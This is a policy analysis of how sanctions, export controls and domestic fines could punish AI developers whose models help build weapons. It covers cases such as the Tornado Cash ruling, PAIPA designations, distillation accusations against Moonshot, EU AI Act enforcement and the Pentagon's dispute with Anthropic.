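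In November 2024 a federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled for the users. IEEPA lets the president block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest, and the court held that property must be something a person can own. The creators of Tornado Cash had permanently given up the power to change or delete its core programs. Nobody could stop anyone else from using them, and they kept running after the sanctions. The court concluded that these programs were not property and that only Congress could extend the law to cover them. The Treasury took Tornado Cash off its list in March 2025.

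Published weights resemble Tornado Cash's core programs in that their creator can't recall them, but weights are easier to own. A developer may hold copyright in the file and set licence terms, and anyone with a copy can alter or delete it. The copies are also stored on many separate computers that all have owners, whereas no one controls the fixed addresses where Tornado Cash's programs sit. A court that followed *Van Loon* could therefore still find that the developer has an interest in the weights, particularly if the licence requires large users to pay. If the developer has given up all its rights, the weights are much more like Tornado Cash's programs.

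Who wins this argument may make little practical difference. The Treasury can list the developer and any foreign company that hosts the file for it, but listing the file itself would be of little use, because a copy on a laptop in Brazil belongs to the laptop's owner and freezing the developer's property does not affect that copy. The ruling also left the people behind the software open to prosecution. In August 2025, a jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the creators of Tornado Cash, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business.

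Sanctions over an open-weight model can therefore punish the developer for publishing it and perhaps stop the developer from making the next one. They have to come early, because they can do very little about a model once it is published.

### Sanctions for stealing trade secrets

The United States has begun to sanction foreign companies in disputes over AI, but for taking American technology, not for helping anyone make a weapon. The main statute is the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, or PAIPA. It applies to foreign persons who "knowingly" engage in or benefit from significant theft of Americans' trade secrets, if the theft seriously threatens American security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability. The president must then choose at least five penalties from a list of twelve that includes an asset freeze and an Entity List entry, according to Foley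 & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions*.

The first use came on 24 February 2026, when the State Department sanctioned a Russian broker of hacking tools known as Operation Zero, its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, and an affiliated company in the United Arab Emirates (King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026)). The case did not involve AI models. The broker had bought secret software flaws from Peter Williams, a former manager at an American defence contractor. A court sentenced Williams to more than seven years in prison on the day of the announcement, according to Foley & Lardner, so the government already had a criminal conviction for the theft when it sanctioned the buyer.

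The second use, on 19 October 2026, did concern AI. The State Department sanctioned Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, the start-up incubator MiraclePlus and three linked entities. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, founded Zhisuan and claimed that it could reproduce Google's AI infrastructure. A jury convicted him in January of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. A judge later dismissed the espionage charges, a decision the Justice Department is appealing, and Ding received twelve months in prison for stealing trade secrets (Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026)).

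MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) lists five penalties on two of MiraclePlus's venture funds: an asset freeze and limits on loans, foreign exchange, bank transfers and American investment. Five is the legal minimum, though the freeze alone is severe. OFAC also issued a licence that gives the funds' business partners time to wind down their dealings. A fund usually backs many start-ups, so the sanctions may hurt founders who had no connection with Google's secrets.

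Both cases had a known act, a named thief and a verdict by an American court. Trade secret theft is also a crime in many countries, including China, so Beijing did not defend it. China's commerce ministry denied that its companies' progress came from stolen secrets, and a week after the sanctions it published draft rules that would let it punish foreign companies for stealing Chinese secrets, Steptoe reported. Both governments condemn the theft, but each trusts only itself to decide who committed it. Governments that agree on a weapons ban could easily disagree in the same way about who broke it.

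### Moonshot and distillation

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distill their own models. American companies object when rivals use distillation to copy their models, and their terms of service usually forbid it. In February 2026 Anthropic said that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fake accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

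On 17 July Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said performed nearly as well as Anthropic's Fable. Five days later Michael Kratsios, President Trump's top technology official, wrote on X that the government had "information" that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. He also said Moonshot had used servers with advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was considering sanctions and a trade blacklisting. The Chinese embassy called Kratsios' claims "entirely unfounded" (AsiaOne). Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). China's government demanded an end to the threats and promised to respond to any real harm (Xinhua, *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese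 AI firms*).

The government's evidence is not public. Anthropic's February figures cover earlier activity, and a distilled model has no reliable mark of its source, so an outsider cannot tell from K3 alone whether the accusation is true. Governments would be in roughly the same position if they accused a developer of helping a weapons programme.

The legal basis was also uncertain. A trade secret has to be secret, but a model gives its answers to anyone who pays, so it is doubtful that collecting them is theft under PAIPA. Moonshot could argue that at most it broke a contract. Commerce could more easily put Moonshot on the Entity List, which requires only a threat to American interests, as it had already done with Zhipu.

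Congress is trying to fill the gap with an April bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would require assessments of such copying, create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions on them. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill but wants changes so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research.

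The Senate's version, the BLADE Act, goes further by making sanctions mandatory. Senators from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), and on 5 August the U.S. Senate referred it to the banking committee. It would work in this order:

1. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, Commerce determines which foreign persons have carried out "model extraction attacks" on closed American models or run networks of fraudulent accounts for the attackers.
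2. Within 210 days, Commerce puts them on the Entity List, together with subsidiaries in which they own at least half.
3. The president blocks their property under IEEPA.
4. The president can waive either penalty by certifying to Congress that this is in the national interest.

Under the bill, an extraction counts as an attack if it gets around access controls, uses false credentials, or breaks terms of service that specifically forbid training other models on the outputs. The last test would let American AI companies write part of the prohibition. If Anthropic changed its terms, the conduct that leads to an asset freeze would change without a vote in Congress. The companies would also supply much of the evidence against their competitors, and Commerce could not publish the companies' confidential information without permission. The bill gives the accused no hearing before the penalties begin.

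One of its provisions would be worth copying in a weapons ban. It lets officials infer the purpose of an extraction from its volume, timing, focus on particular capabilities and coordinated use of many accounts. A weapons ban could similarly let officials infer what a developer knew from repeated alarms on one account, renewed subscriptions and warnings that managers ignored. This would give companies better notice than "materially contributed" does, and it would rely on facts a court can check.

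But a sanction for distillation does not make models safer. Moonshot could be guilty of copying even if K3 refuses every request for help with a pathogen, and the sanction would not apply to a company that developed a dangerous model on its own. It depends on whose work went into the model, and other countries have little reason to enforce it unless their own companies are losing money.

Neither The Business Times, in late November, nor VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), on 3 December, reports that the United States has listed Moonshot or explains why it has not. The government may have doubted its evidence or legal basis, or wanted to protect its talks with China. If the threat of sanctions depends on the state of diplomacy, developers can learn very little from it about which conduct to avoid.

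Washington has also put pressure on Moonshot by restricting its access to rented computing power. In the spring, *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the think tank IAPS, called for a policy on the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. A Commerce rule that took effect on 19 November now requires licences for certain foreign data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China. Moonshot rents most of its computing and prefers foreign providers, so the rule affects it more than many of its rivals. The rule applies because Moonshot has its headquarters in China, so Commerce did not have to show that the company had copied anything, and proof that it hadn't would not exempt it.

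## Fines and orders against AI developers under domestic law

Governments use blacklists mainly against companies they cannot otherwise reach. A developer with customers, offices and bank accounts in a country is already subject to that country's regulators and courts, which can demand documents, order changes and impose fines. Regulators and courts can also fit these measures to the violation, whereas an asset freeze would cut off every hospital and bank that relies on the developer's models. In the hypothetical case, country A could take these measures against the developer, as could any other country where the developer sells access.

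### The EU's two levels of fines

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that supplies AI systems or models in the EU, wherever it is based. A company that engages in a practice banned by Article 5, such as social scoring, can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties and can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaking them, again whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the limits are €1.4 billion and €600 million.

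The Act covers AI help with weapons through its duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", not through Article 5. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 requires providers to test these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The risks they must address include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

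The Commission therefore could not fine the developer in the hypothetical case merely because its model helped the five. It would have to show that the developer had intentionally or negligently failed to assess or reduce the risk. A developer that had tested its model for such help, installed sensible filters and quickly blocked new ways around them would probably escape a fine. One that had skipped the tests could be fined even if nobody had ever misused its model. The firm in B would face little risk, because the weapons duties fall on the maker of the model and a laboratory assistant is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

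This is close to the second paragraph of the model clause, which also punishes negligence. But the Act has no equivalent of "critical help", so it does not specify how much risk is too much. Most leading developers, though not Meta, have signed a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to comply (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Even under the code, each company drafts its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the Commission's AI Office judges whether those criteria are good enough.

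Under the two levels, an employer that runs emotion-recognition software on its staff faces a higher maximum fine than a developer whose carelessness helps to arm terrorists. This is odd, but it has some logic, since the employer can easily tell that it is breaking the rule. If EU lawmakers wanted the higher fine for help with weapons, they could add it to the list of bans in Article 5, which the Commission has to review every year. They have already extended the list once, to ban systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent from 2 December 2026. A ban on help with weapons would be harder to write, for the same reasons that the model clause is so long.

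### Enforcement in the EU so far

The AI Office has been able to enforce the duties on model providers since 2 August 2026. It can request documents, evaluate the model, and order the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, counts the power to restrict access among the main changes. For a large developer, losing the European market could easily cost more than a fine. The provider can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

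The office sent its first formal requests in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, and went to companies including developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers.

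In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information on how many recent safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also summarizes an open letter that urges EU leaders to follow up these requests with evaluations, market removal and fines. The signatories want the EU to be able to check developers' claims about themselves, because the strictest duties depend on the developers' own declarations.

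Draft rules from October would give the EU's AI Office five years to impose a fine, and any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). Fining an American company also provokes political opposition. When the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences, as Soares recounts.

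Few other governments could start such a case. Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Several others have set up bodies to test models, but almost none of these bodies can act on their findings.

### What American law punishes

The main American laws that could apply to a developer differ enormously in their penalties:

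| Law | What it punishes | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Missing documents, false statements about catastrophic risk, unreported incidents, breaking one's own safety framework | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much the same | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Federal biological weapons statute | Knowingly making such weapons, or knowingly assisting a foreign state or an organisation to do so | Life in prison |
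| Federal chemical weapons statute | Knowingly making such weapons, or knowingly assisting anyone "in any way" to do so | Life in prison, or death if someone dies |
| Federal statute on weapons information | Teaching someone to make a weapon of mass destruction, with intent or knowledge that it will serve a violent crime | 20 years in prison |

Neither state law punishes a developer for causing harm. A developer could honestly publish a weak safety framework, follow it, report the resulting disaster on time and owe no fine in California. Because a company can violate SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework, a cautious lawyer would advise it to promise less. The fines are also small. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, though a state could fine it for several violations. Illinois's SB 315 takes broadly the same approach, regulating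 safety practices and disclosure.

A bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have imposed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only after legislators accepted changes that dropped the ban and cut the fines.

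Federal criminal law punishes companies as well as individuals for helping with weapons. The information statute fits a chatbot best, because it covers distributing information "by any means" about all or part of the manufacture of a weapon. It applies even if the recipient never builds anything, which would suit the hypothetical case, where the police arrived early. But a prosecutor would have to prove that the developer intended the information to be used for a violent crime, or knew that the recipient intended to use it for one.

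That is difficult to prove about a company whose product wrote the answer. American law generally treats what employees know as the company's knowledge, but a model is not an employee. Even if the five had told the chatbot exactly what they were planning, that would not show that anybody at the developer knew. Knowledge would be easier to prove if a safety analyst had read the conversation and told a manager that the customer was growing a pathogen to kill people, and the manager had kept the account open. In practice, the knowledge might be split among employees, with one seeing the alarm and another renewing the subscription. In 1987 a federal appeals court let a jury add together what different employees of the Bank of New England knew, but other courts have been wary of doing this.

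Courts may also read these statutes narrowly. In 2014 the Supreme Court overturned the chemical weapons conviction of Carol Anne Bond, who had smeared irritant chemicals on a rival's doorknob and caused a minor burn. The Court held that Congress had not clearly meant to turn a local assault into a chemical weapons crime. That ruling might help a developer charged over a customer's vague questions about poisons, but it would not help one that knowingly assisted a terrorist cell.

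American law therefore punishes deliberate help very severely but bad paperwork very lightly. A careless developer fits neither description. It might have to pay damages if victims sued, but in the hypothetical case the five hurt nobody, so nobody has a claim.

### The supply chain designation

In 2026 the US government took two much harsher measures against Anthropic, a leading developer, but neither was a penalty for helping anyone build a weapon.

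The first followed a contract dispute. The Department of War wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what is needed for national security. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company. The Pentagon quickly signed a deal with OpenAI, which accepted "any lawful use", according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing*.

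Hegseth relied on two procurement statutes. Anthropic challenged each in a different court and won the first case on 27 August. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin found that the government's entire rationale was a four-page memo, written after two of the three measures it was supposed to justify. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and that Anthropic had no access to it once it was running in a national security system. Its remaining argument was that the department could not trust a company that criticized it in the press. Lin held that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a hearing. The statute also did not apply, because it concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary".

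Anthropic lost the second case on 25 September, when the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against it two to one. The statute in that case covers the risk that anyone, not only an adversary, might sabotage a product, build harmful functions into it, take data from it "or otherwise manipulate" it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulating it, and did not require a bad motive. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, as the words around it do.

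The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, though the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to grant the rehearing, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

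The Pentagon has a reasonable concern. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier of vital technology keeps control over lawful uses of it. But the department could have addressed this by buying from another supplier, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help it switch. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that the Pentagon had announced the designation before finding reasons for it.

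A clear law could have prevented most of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. If Congress had already banned the use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, "all lawful uses" would have excluded both, and Anthropic would have had nothing to refuse. If Congress had expressly allowed them, the Pentagon could have stated the requirement when it first sought suppliers, and Anthropic could have declined to bid. A ban that covered only assistance with mass-casualty weapons would not have settled the dispute, because neither use involves designing such weapons.

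Such a ban would matter in the next dispute, however. To obey the model clause, a developer would have to train its models to refuse certain requests, which the D.C. Circuit now treats as manipulation. A defence laboratory that wanted help with pathogens could cite those refusals as a supply chain risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court cited occasions when Claude had refused government requests, even though Anthropic had since resolved them. One involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which had been using the ordinary commercial model. A statute that required refusals except for protective work would give the developer a legal reason for its safeguards and let the agency get help with that work.

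Both courts accepted that Anthropic did not intend sabotage, but they reached opposite results on the designation, largely because one statute uses the verb "subvert" and the other uses "manipulate". A government could use a weapons ban drafted with a loose verb against almost any developer it disliked.

### The order to cut off foreign users

In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Kerry, a former acting commerce secretary, writes in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (2026) that the order "effectively" shut the models down. He says the administration moved within a few weeks from opposing any AI regulation to voluntary reviews of new models and then to this order. He does not name a statute as its basis or a particular misuse that prompted it.

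The focus on foreign nationals suggests that the legal basis was export control law. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The Commerce Department can also tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence, as it did in 2022 with Nvidia's sales of advanced chips to China. If export control law was the basis, Anthropic could have objected that the department has traditionally not treated the use of software over the internet as an export when the user never receives a copy.

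Kerry describes political consequences. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, called the cutoff "another wake-up call" for Europe, and governments already funding their own AI projects had a new reason to continue. Kerry counts about 135 such projects in 46 countries. He wants Congress to replace these sudden policy changes with a law on reviewing advanced models and taking reasonable care in releasing them. The US government was still interested in the technology, and by late August, according to Lin's ruling, it was discussing sensitive work with Anthropic on Mythos.

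A prohibition like the model clause would have required the government to consider whether Mythos 5 gave critical help with a weapon and whether Anthropic's precautions were reasonable. The users' citizenship would have been irrelevant. An order based on nationality blocks a hospital in Lyon but lets an American with the same plans as the five keep his account. Under such a clause, Anthropic would also have known the test before it released the models and could have prepared for it.

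The government might still have ordered a suspension. Anthropic had written that Mythos 5 without safeguards could help well-resourced attackers, so a regulator could reasonably have asked for proof that the safeguards worked. The EU's AI Act allows such an order, but the Commission can demand measures against a risk only after its evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The company would then know what it had to fix to return to the market.

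### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the president and six executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Under the one-page accord, each company is to monitor its models for dangers that include biosecurity and chemical threats, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of overseeing these measures.

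The accord does not forbid any use of AI or say how much help with a weapon is too much. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government does not appoint the auditors and that the document sets no method for their tests. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. The text does allow for governments to turn its measures into law later.

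A company that ignored its auditor would therefore owe nothing under the accord. The Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that deceive customers with false promises, but the accord's promises are so general that they are hard to prove false. California has a better chance of penalizing a signatory. If the company copies the accord's commitments into the safety framework it must publish under SB 53 and then breaks them, the state can fine it up to $1 million. A company can avoid this fine by leaving the commitments out of its framework.

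## Whether sanctions would change what developers and states do

California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is unlikely to change a large developer's plans. Other sanctions are far more damaging, but whether they work depends partly on what the government is trying to achieve.

A state may impose sanctions to deter other developers from skipping precautions. It may also want to coerce the target, for example by making the developer in the hypothetical case repair its safeguards or A's government open an investigation. If it doesn't expect the target to change its mind, it can still constrain the target by denying it chips or money. Sanctions also signal to others that the conduct broke a rule.

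The aim of getting a developer to repair its safeguards can conflict with the aim of limiting its access to chips. A developer has good reason to repair its safeguards if it will get its chips back once they pass a test, but much less if the government plans to restrict its supply permanently.

### How often sanctions have worked

The best-known estimate of how often sanctions work comes from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), which covers 174 cases of sanctions threatened or imposed between the First World War and 2000. It scores each case from 1 to 4 on how far the government imposing the sanctions got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. A case counts as a success if the product of the two scores is 9 or more. By this measure, sanctions succeeded in about a third of all cases. They succeeded in about half the attempts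 to obtain a modest policy change, but in only about three in ten attempts to change a government or weaken its military.

A case can score 9 even if the government also used force. Pape (1997) objected to this in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*. An earlier edition had counted 40 of its 115 cases as successes, and he accepted only 5 of them, about 4% of the 115. Of the other 35, he judged that direct or indirect force had settled 18. He found no evidence that the target had made the concession in 8, 6 did not meet his definition of economic sanctions, and 3 were unclear.

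Kimberly Ann Elliott, who co-wrote the original study, disputed the recount, and Pape answered in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. They disagree largely because Hufbauer and colleagues asked whether sanctions had helped, while Pape asked whether sanctions could achieve a political goal without force. Pape's test is the right one for anyone who hopes that sanctions will succeed on their own. A government that also has diplomats, police and regulators working on the case can reasonably use the looser test.

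The policy advice drawn from these cases is less well supported than the overall rate. Drury (1998) reanalysed the data in *Revisiting "Economic Sanctions Reconsidered"* and found that most of the relationships behind the original study's recommendations were not statistically significant.

The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of scholars and officials, studied how well UN sanctions on particular people, companies and goods coerced targets, constrained them and sent a signal. Its *Designing United Nations Targeted Sanctions* (2012) covers 56 episodes and scores each aim separately, rating the outcome from 1 to 5 and the sanctions' contribution to it from 0 to 5. Sanctions counted as effective if the outcome scored at least 4 and the contribution at least 3. On this preliminary count, they were effective 13% of the time for coercion, 42% for constraint and 43% for signalling. *How and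 When Do Sanctions Work?*, by Biersteker and van Bergeijk, gives lower, later figures of 10% for coercion and 27% each for constraint and signalling.

Even these rates may overstate how well sanctions work. Eckert (2016), who helped run the project, testified to the US Senate that diplomatic negotiations accompanied more than 95% of the 63 episodes in the final data, and some use of force accompanied 52%. This makes it hard to know how much the sanctions contributed. It is also easy to claim that sanctions succeeded at signalling. Pape criticises David Baldwin for treating any cost to the target as at least a partial success, because sanctions could then never fail.

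Coercion has worked best when the demand was narrow. In April 1999 Libya handed over two suspects in the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103, and the Security Council suspended its sanctions. Both sides could tell whether Libya had complied. An order to close certain accounts and pass a stated test would be similarly clear to a developer, unlike an order to "make AI safe."

The target also has to depend on the trade it would lose. In Biersteker and van Bergeijk's figures, sanctions succeed in almost half of cases where trade between the two countries exceeds 10% of the target's GDP, compared with a third of all cases. Trade in goods between the United States and China is only about 3% of China's GDP. Delay also helps the target. About 40% of successes come in the first year, while some 60% of failures last more than three years.

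In *Hit It with Your Best Shot*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Kilcrease (2026) compared 20 American campaigns of economic pressure, including old embargoes, financial sanctions, technology controls and tariffs. She assessed each on 11 criteria that researchers associate with success. She chose the cases partly for their range of outcomes, so the share that succeeded is not a reliable estimate of how often such campaigns work. Her main conclusion about leverage is that it comes more from the overall economic balance between the two countries than from control of a single vital good. She also concludes that rivals matter as much as allies, since either can supply what the United States withholds, and that targets always adapt.

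### Threats that never have to be carried out

Most of these counts look mainly at sanctions that governments imposed, so they can miss cases where the threat was enough. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that this has hidden most of the success of sanctions against the spread of nuclear weapons. Laws that Congress passed in the late 1970s made the American threat credible. After that, governments that depended heavily on American trade or protection mostly did not start weapons programmes, for fear of losing it. The governments that went ahead were isolated and had little to lose, so the sanctions that the United States imposed usually failed.

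Miller tested this argument on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, on a new data set of American nonproliferation sanctions, and on the histories of the South Korean and Taiwanese nuclear programmes. He found that since the late 1970s sanctions have deterred states from starting programmes but have not stopped programmes already under way. Miller's thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, adds that a credible threat can still halt a running programme if the government depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions.

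In January 1976, South Korea cancelled its plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. American officials had warned that the purchase would endanger both American loans for the country's reactors and the alliance that protected it from North Korea. Few AI developers or their governments face a threat of that size.

Export controls, rather than sanctions, may explain the trend. The main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India's 1974 test and tightened their controls at about the same time as Congress passed its laws. Some governments may not have started weapons programmes because they could not get the equipment. The two causes are hard to separate because nobody can observe a programme that a leader decided not to start. The distinction may matter less for AI policy, because a government that controls the supply of chips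 can use the threat of sanctions as a deterrent and also restrict access to the chips.

Deterrence also requires the sanctioning government to leave compliant states alone, because leaders who expect punishment whatever they do have little reason to comply. Miller made this point in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019). Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the 1991 war, but the sanctions stayed and the United States invaded in 2003. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, and eight years later the United States backed the air campaign that toppled its leader. In 2018 the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran despite evidence that Iran was keeping to the nuclear deal.

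### What a developer would calculate

The basic condition for deterrence is that the chance of punishment, multiplied by the penalty, must exceed the gain from breaking the rule:

*p* × *F* > *G*

Here *p* is the chance that the developer is caught and punished, *F* is what it loses from the punishment, and *G* is what it gains by breaking the rule. For a careless developer, *G* is mostly the money saved on tests and safeguards, plus the profit from releasing a model sooner.

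A developer with a turnover of $50 billion would face a fine of $1.5 billion at the EU's maximum rate of 3% for providers of general-purpose models. If the chance of punishment is 20%, the expected fine is $0.3 billion. If skipping the tests would bring in an extra $0.5 billion, the fine would not deter the developer. It would do so only if the chance of punishment rose above one in three, or if the fine rose above $2.5 billion, which is 5% of turnover.

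The true figure is probably lower than $0.3 billion because punishment comes late. The draft EU rules would give the AI Office at least five years to impose a fine. A company that discounts future costs at 10% a year would treat an expected cost of $0.3 billion in five years as about $0.19 billion today.

Losing a market or a supply of chips costs much more. The following figures assume that half of any lost revenue would have been profit:

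| Penalty | Cost if imposed | Chance | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of 3% of turnover | $1.5 billion | 20% | $0.3 billion |
| Fine of 7% of turnover | $3.5 billion | 20% | $0.7 billion |
| Two years' exclusion from a market that provides a fifth of turnover | $10 billion | 20% | $2 billion |
| Two years without new chips, which reduces turnover by 40% | $20 billion | 20% | $4 billion |
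| The same loss of chips | $20 billion | 2% | $0.4 billion |

The last row is the most realistic warning. A government that would readily fine a developer may hesitate to impose a penalty that would cripple it, since customers, investors and perhaps the government's own army would suffer too. If the harsher penalty is only a tenth as likely as the fine, it deters hardly more than the fine does. Developers have seen governments hesitate, as the US government did after threatening to sanction Moonshot over distillation.

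Mistaken punishment also weakens deterrence. If a careful developer still runs a 5% risk of the $1.5 billion fine, precautions lower its risk from 20% to 5%. They then reduce its expected fine by $225 million, a quarter less than if careful developers were never fined. Mistakes are likely in this field. Of the 44 countries that others have suspected of pursuing biological weapons since 1915, 18 probably never had a programme, according to a study cited in the collection edited by Paxton.

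The formula also works only if managers weigh the odds calmly. Biersteker and van Bergeijk observe that leaders who fear for their survival tend to gamble. A start-up with six months of cash left is in that position, since it will close anyway if its next model is late. The five people in the hypothetical case would be even harder to deter, because they already accept the risk of prison or death. A government can realistically hope only to constrain such people, by keeping critical help and laboratory supplies out of their reach.

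### What carries over to AI

None of this evidence concerns AI sanctions, and most of it concerns states. Two Chinese companies are a better guide to how a developer might react. In April 2018 the United States barred American firms from supplying ZTE, a telecoms equipment maker that had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. By June it had agreed to pay $1 billion, place another $400 million in escrow, replace its board and accept compliance officers chosen by the US government.

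The United States put Huawei, ZTE's larger rival, on the Entity List in May 2019. Huawei's revenue fell by almost 30% in 2021, but the company had stockpiled chips and invested heavily in Chinese suppliers. In August 2023 it released a phone with an advanced processor made in China. Huawei had more money to adapt than ZTE, which had depended on American parts, and it never got an offer like ZTE's to restore its access if it met stated terms.

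A leading AI developer depends on imported or outsourced chips about as heavily as ZTE did. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train leading models, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced ones, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print their finest features. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) argues that civilian reactors attract monitoring and make a country more vulnerable to sanctions. Large orders of AI chips could have the same two effects on a developer.

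The leverage from chips probably won't last. The American export controls of 2022 gave China a strong reason to make its own chips. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a model that matched some of the best American ones, trained on chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with those controls. Kilcrease's warning about single vital goods applies here. If suppliers elsewhere catch up, a threat to withhold chips will deter much less than it does today.

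A student essay, China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), applies three conditions for economic leverage from the political scientist William Norris. The target must need the trade more than the sender does and have no easy substitute, and the demand must be small compared with what the target stands to lose. The essay argues that American tariffs and export controls met none of these conditions in China's case, partly because China would not accept lasting dependence on a rival.

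A narrow weapons ban does much better on the last condition. A developer that refuses to help terrorists grow pathogens loses some money, and its government gives up almost nothing. That advantage disappears if Beijing believes the ban is a pretext for holding back Chinese AI. Beijing has some grounds for suspicion, since Washington already restricts chip exports for that purpose.

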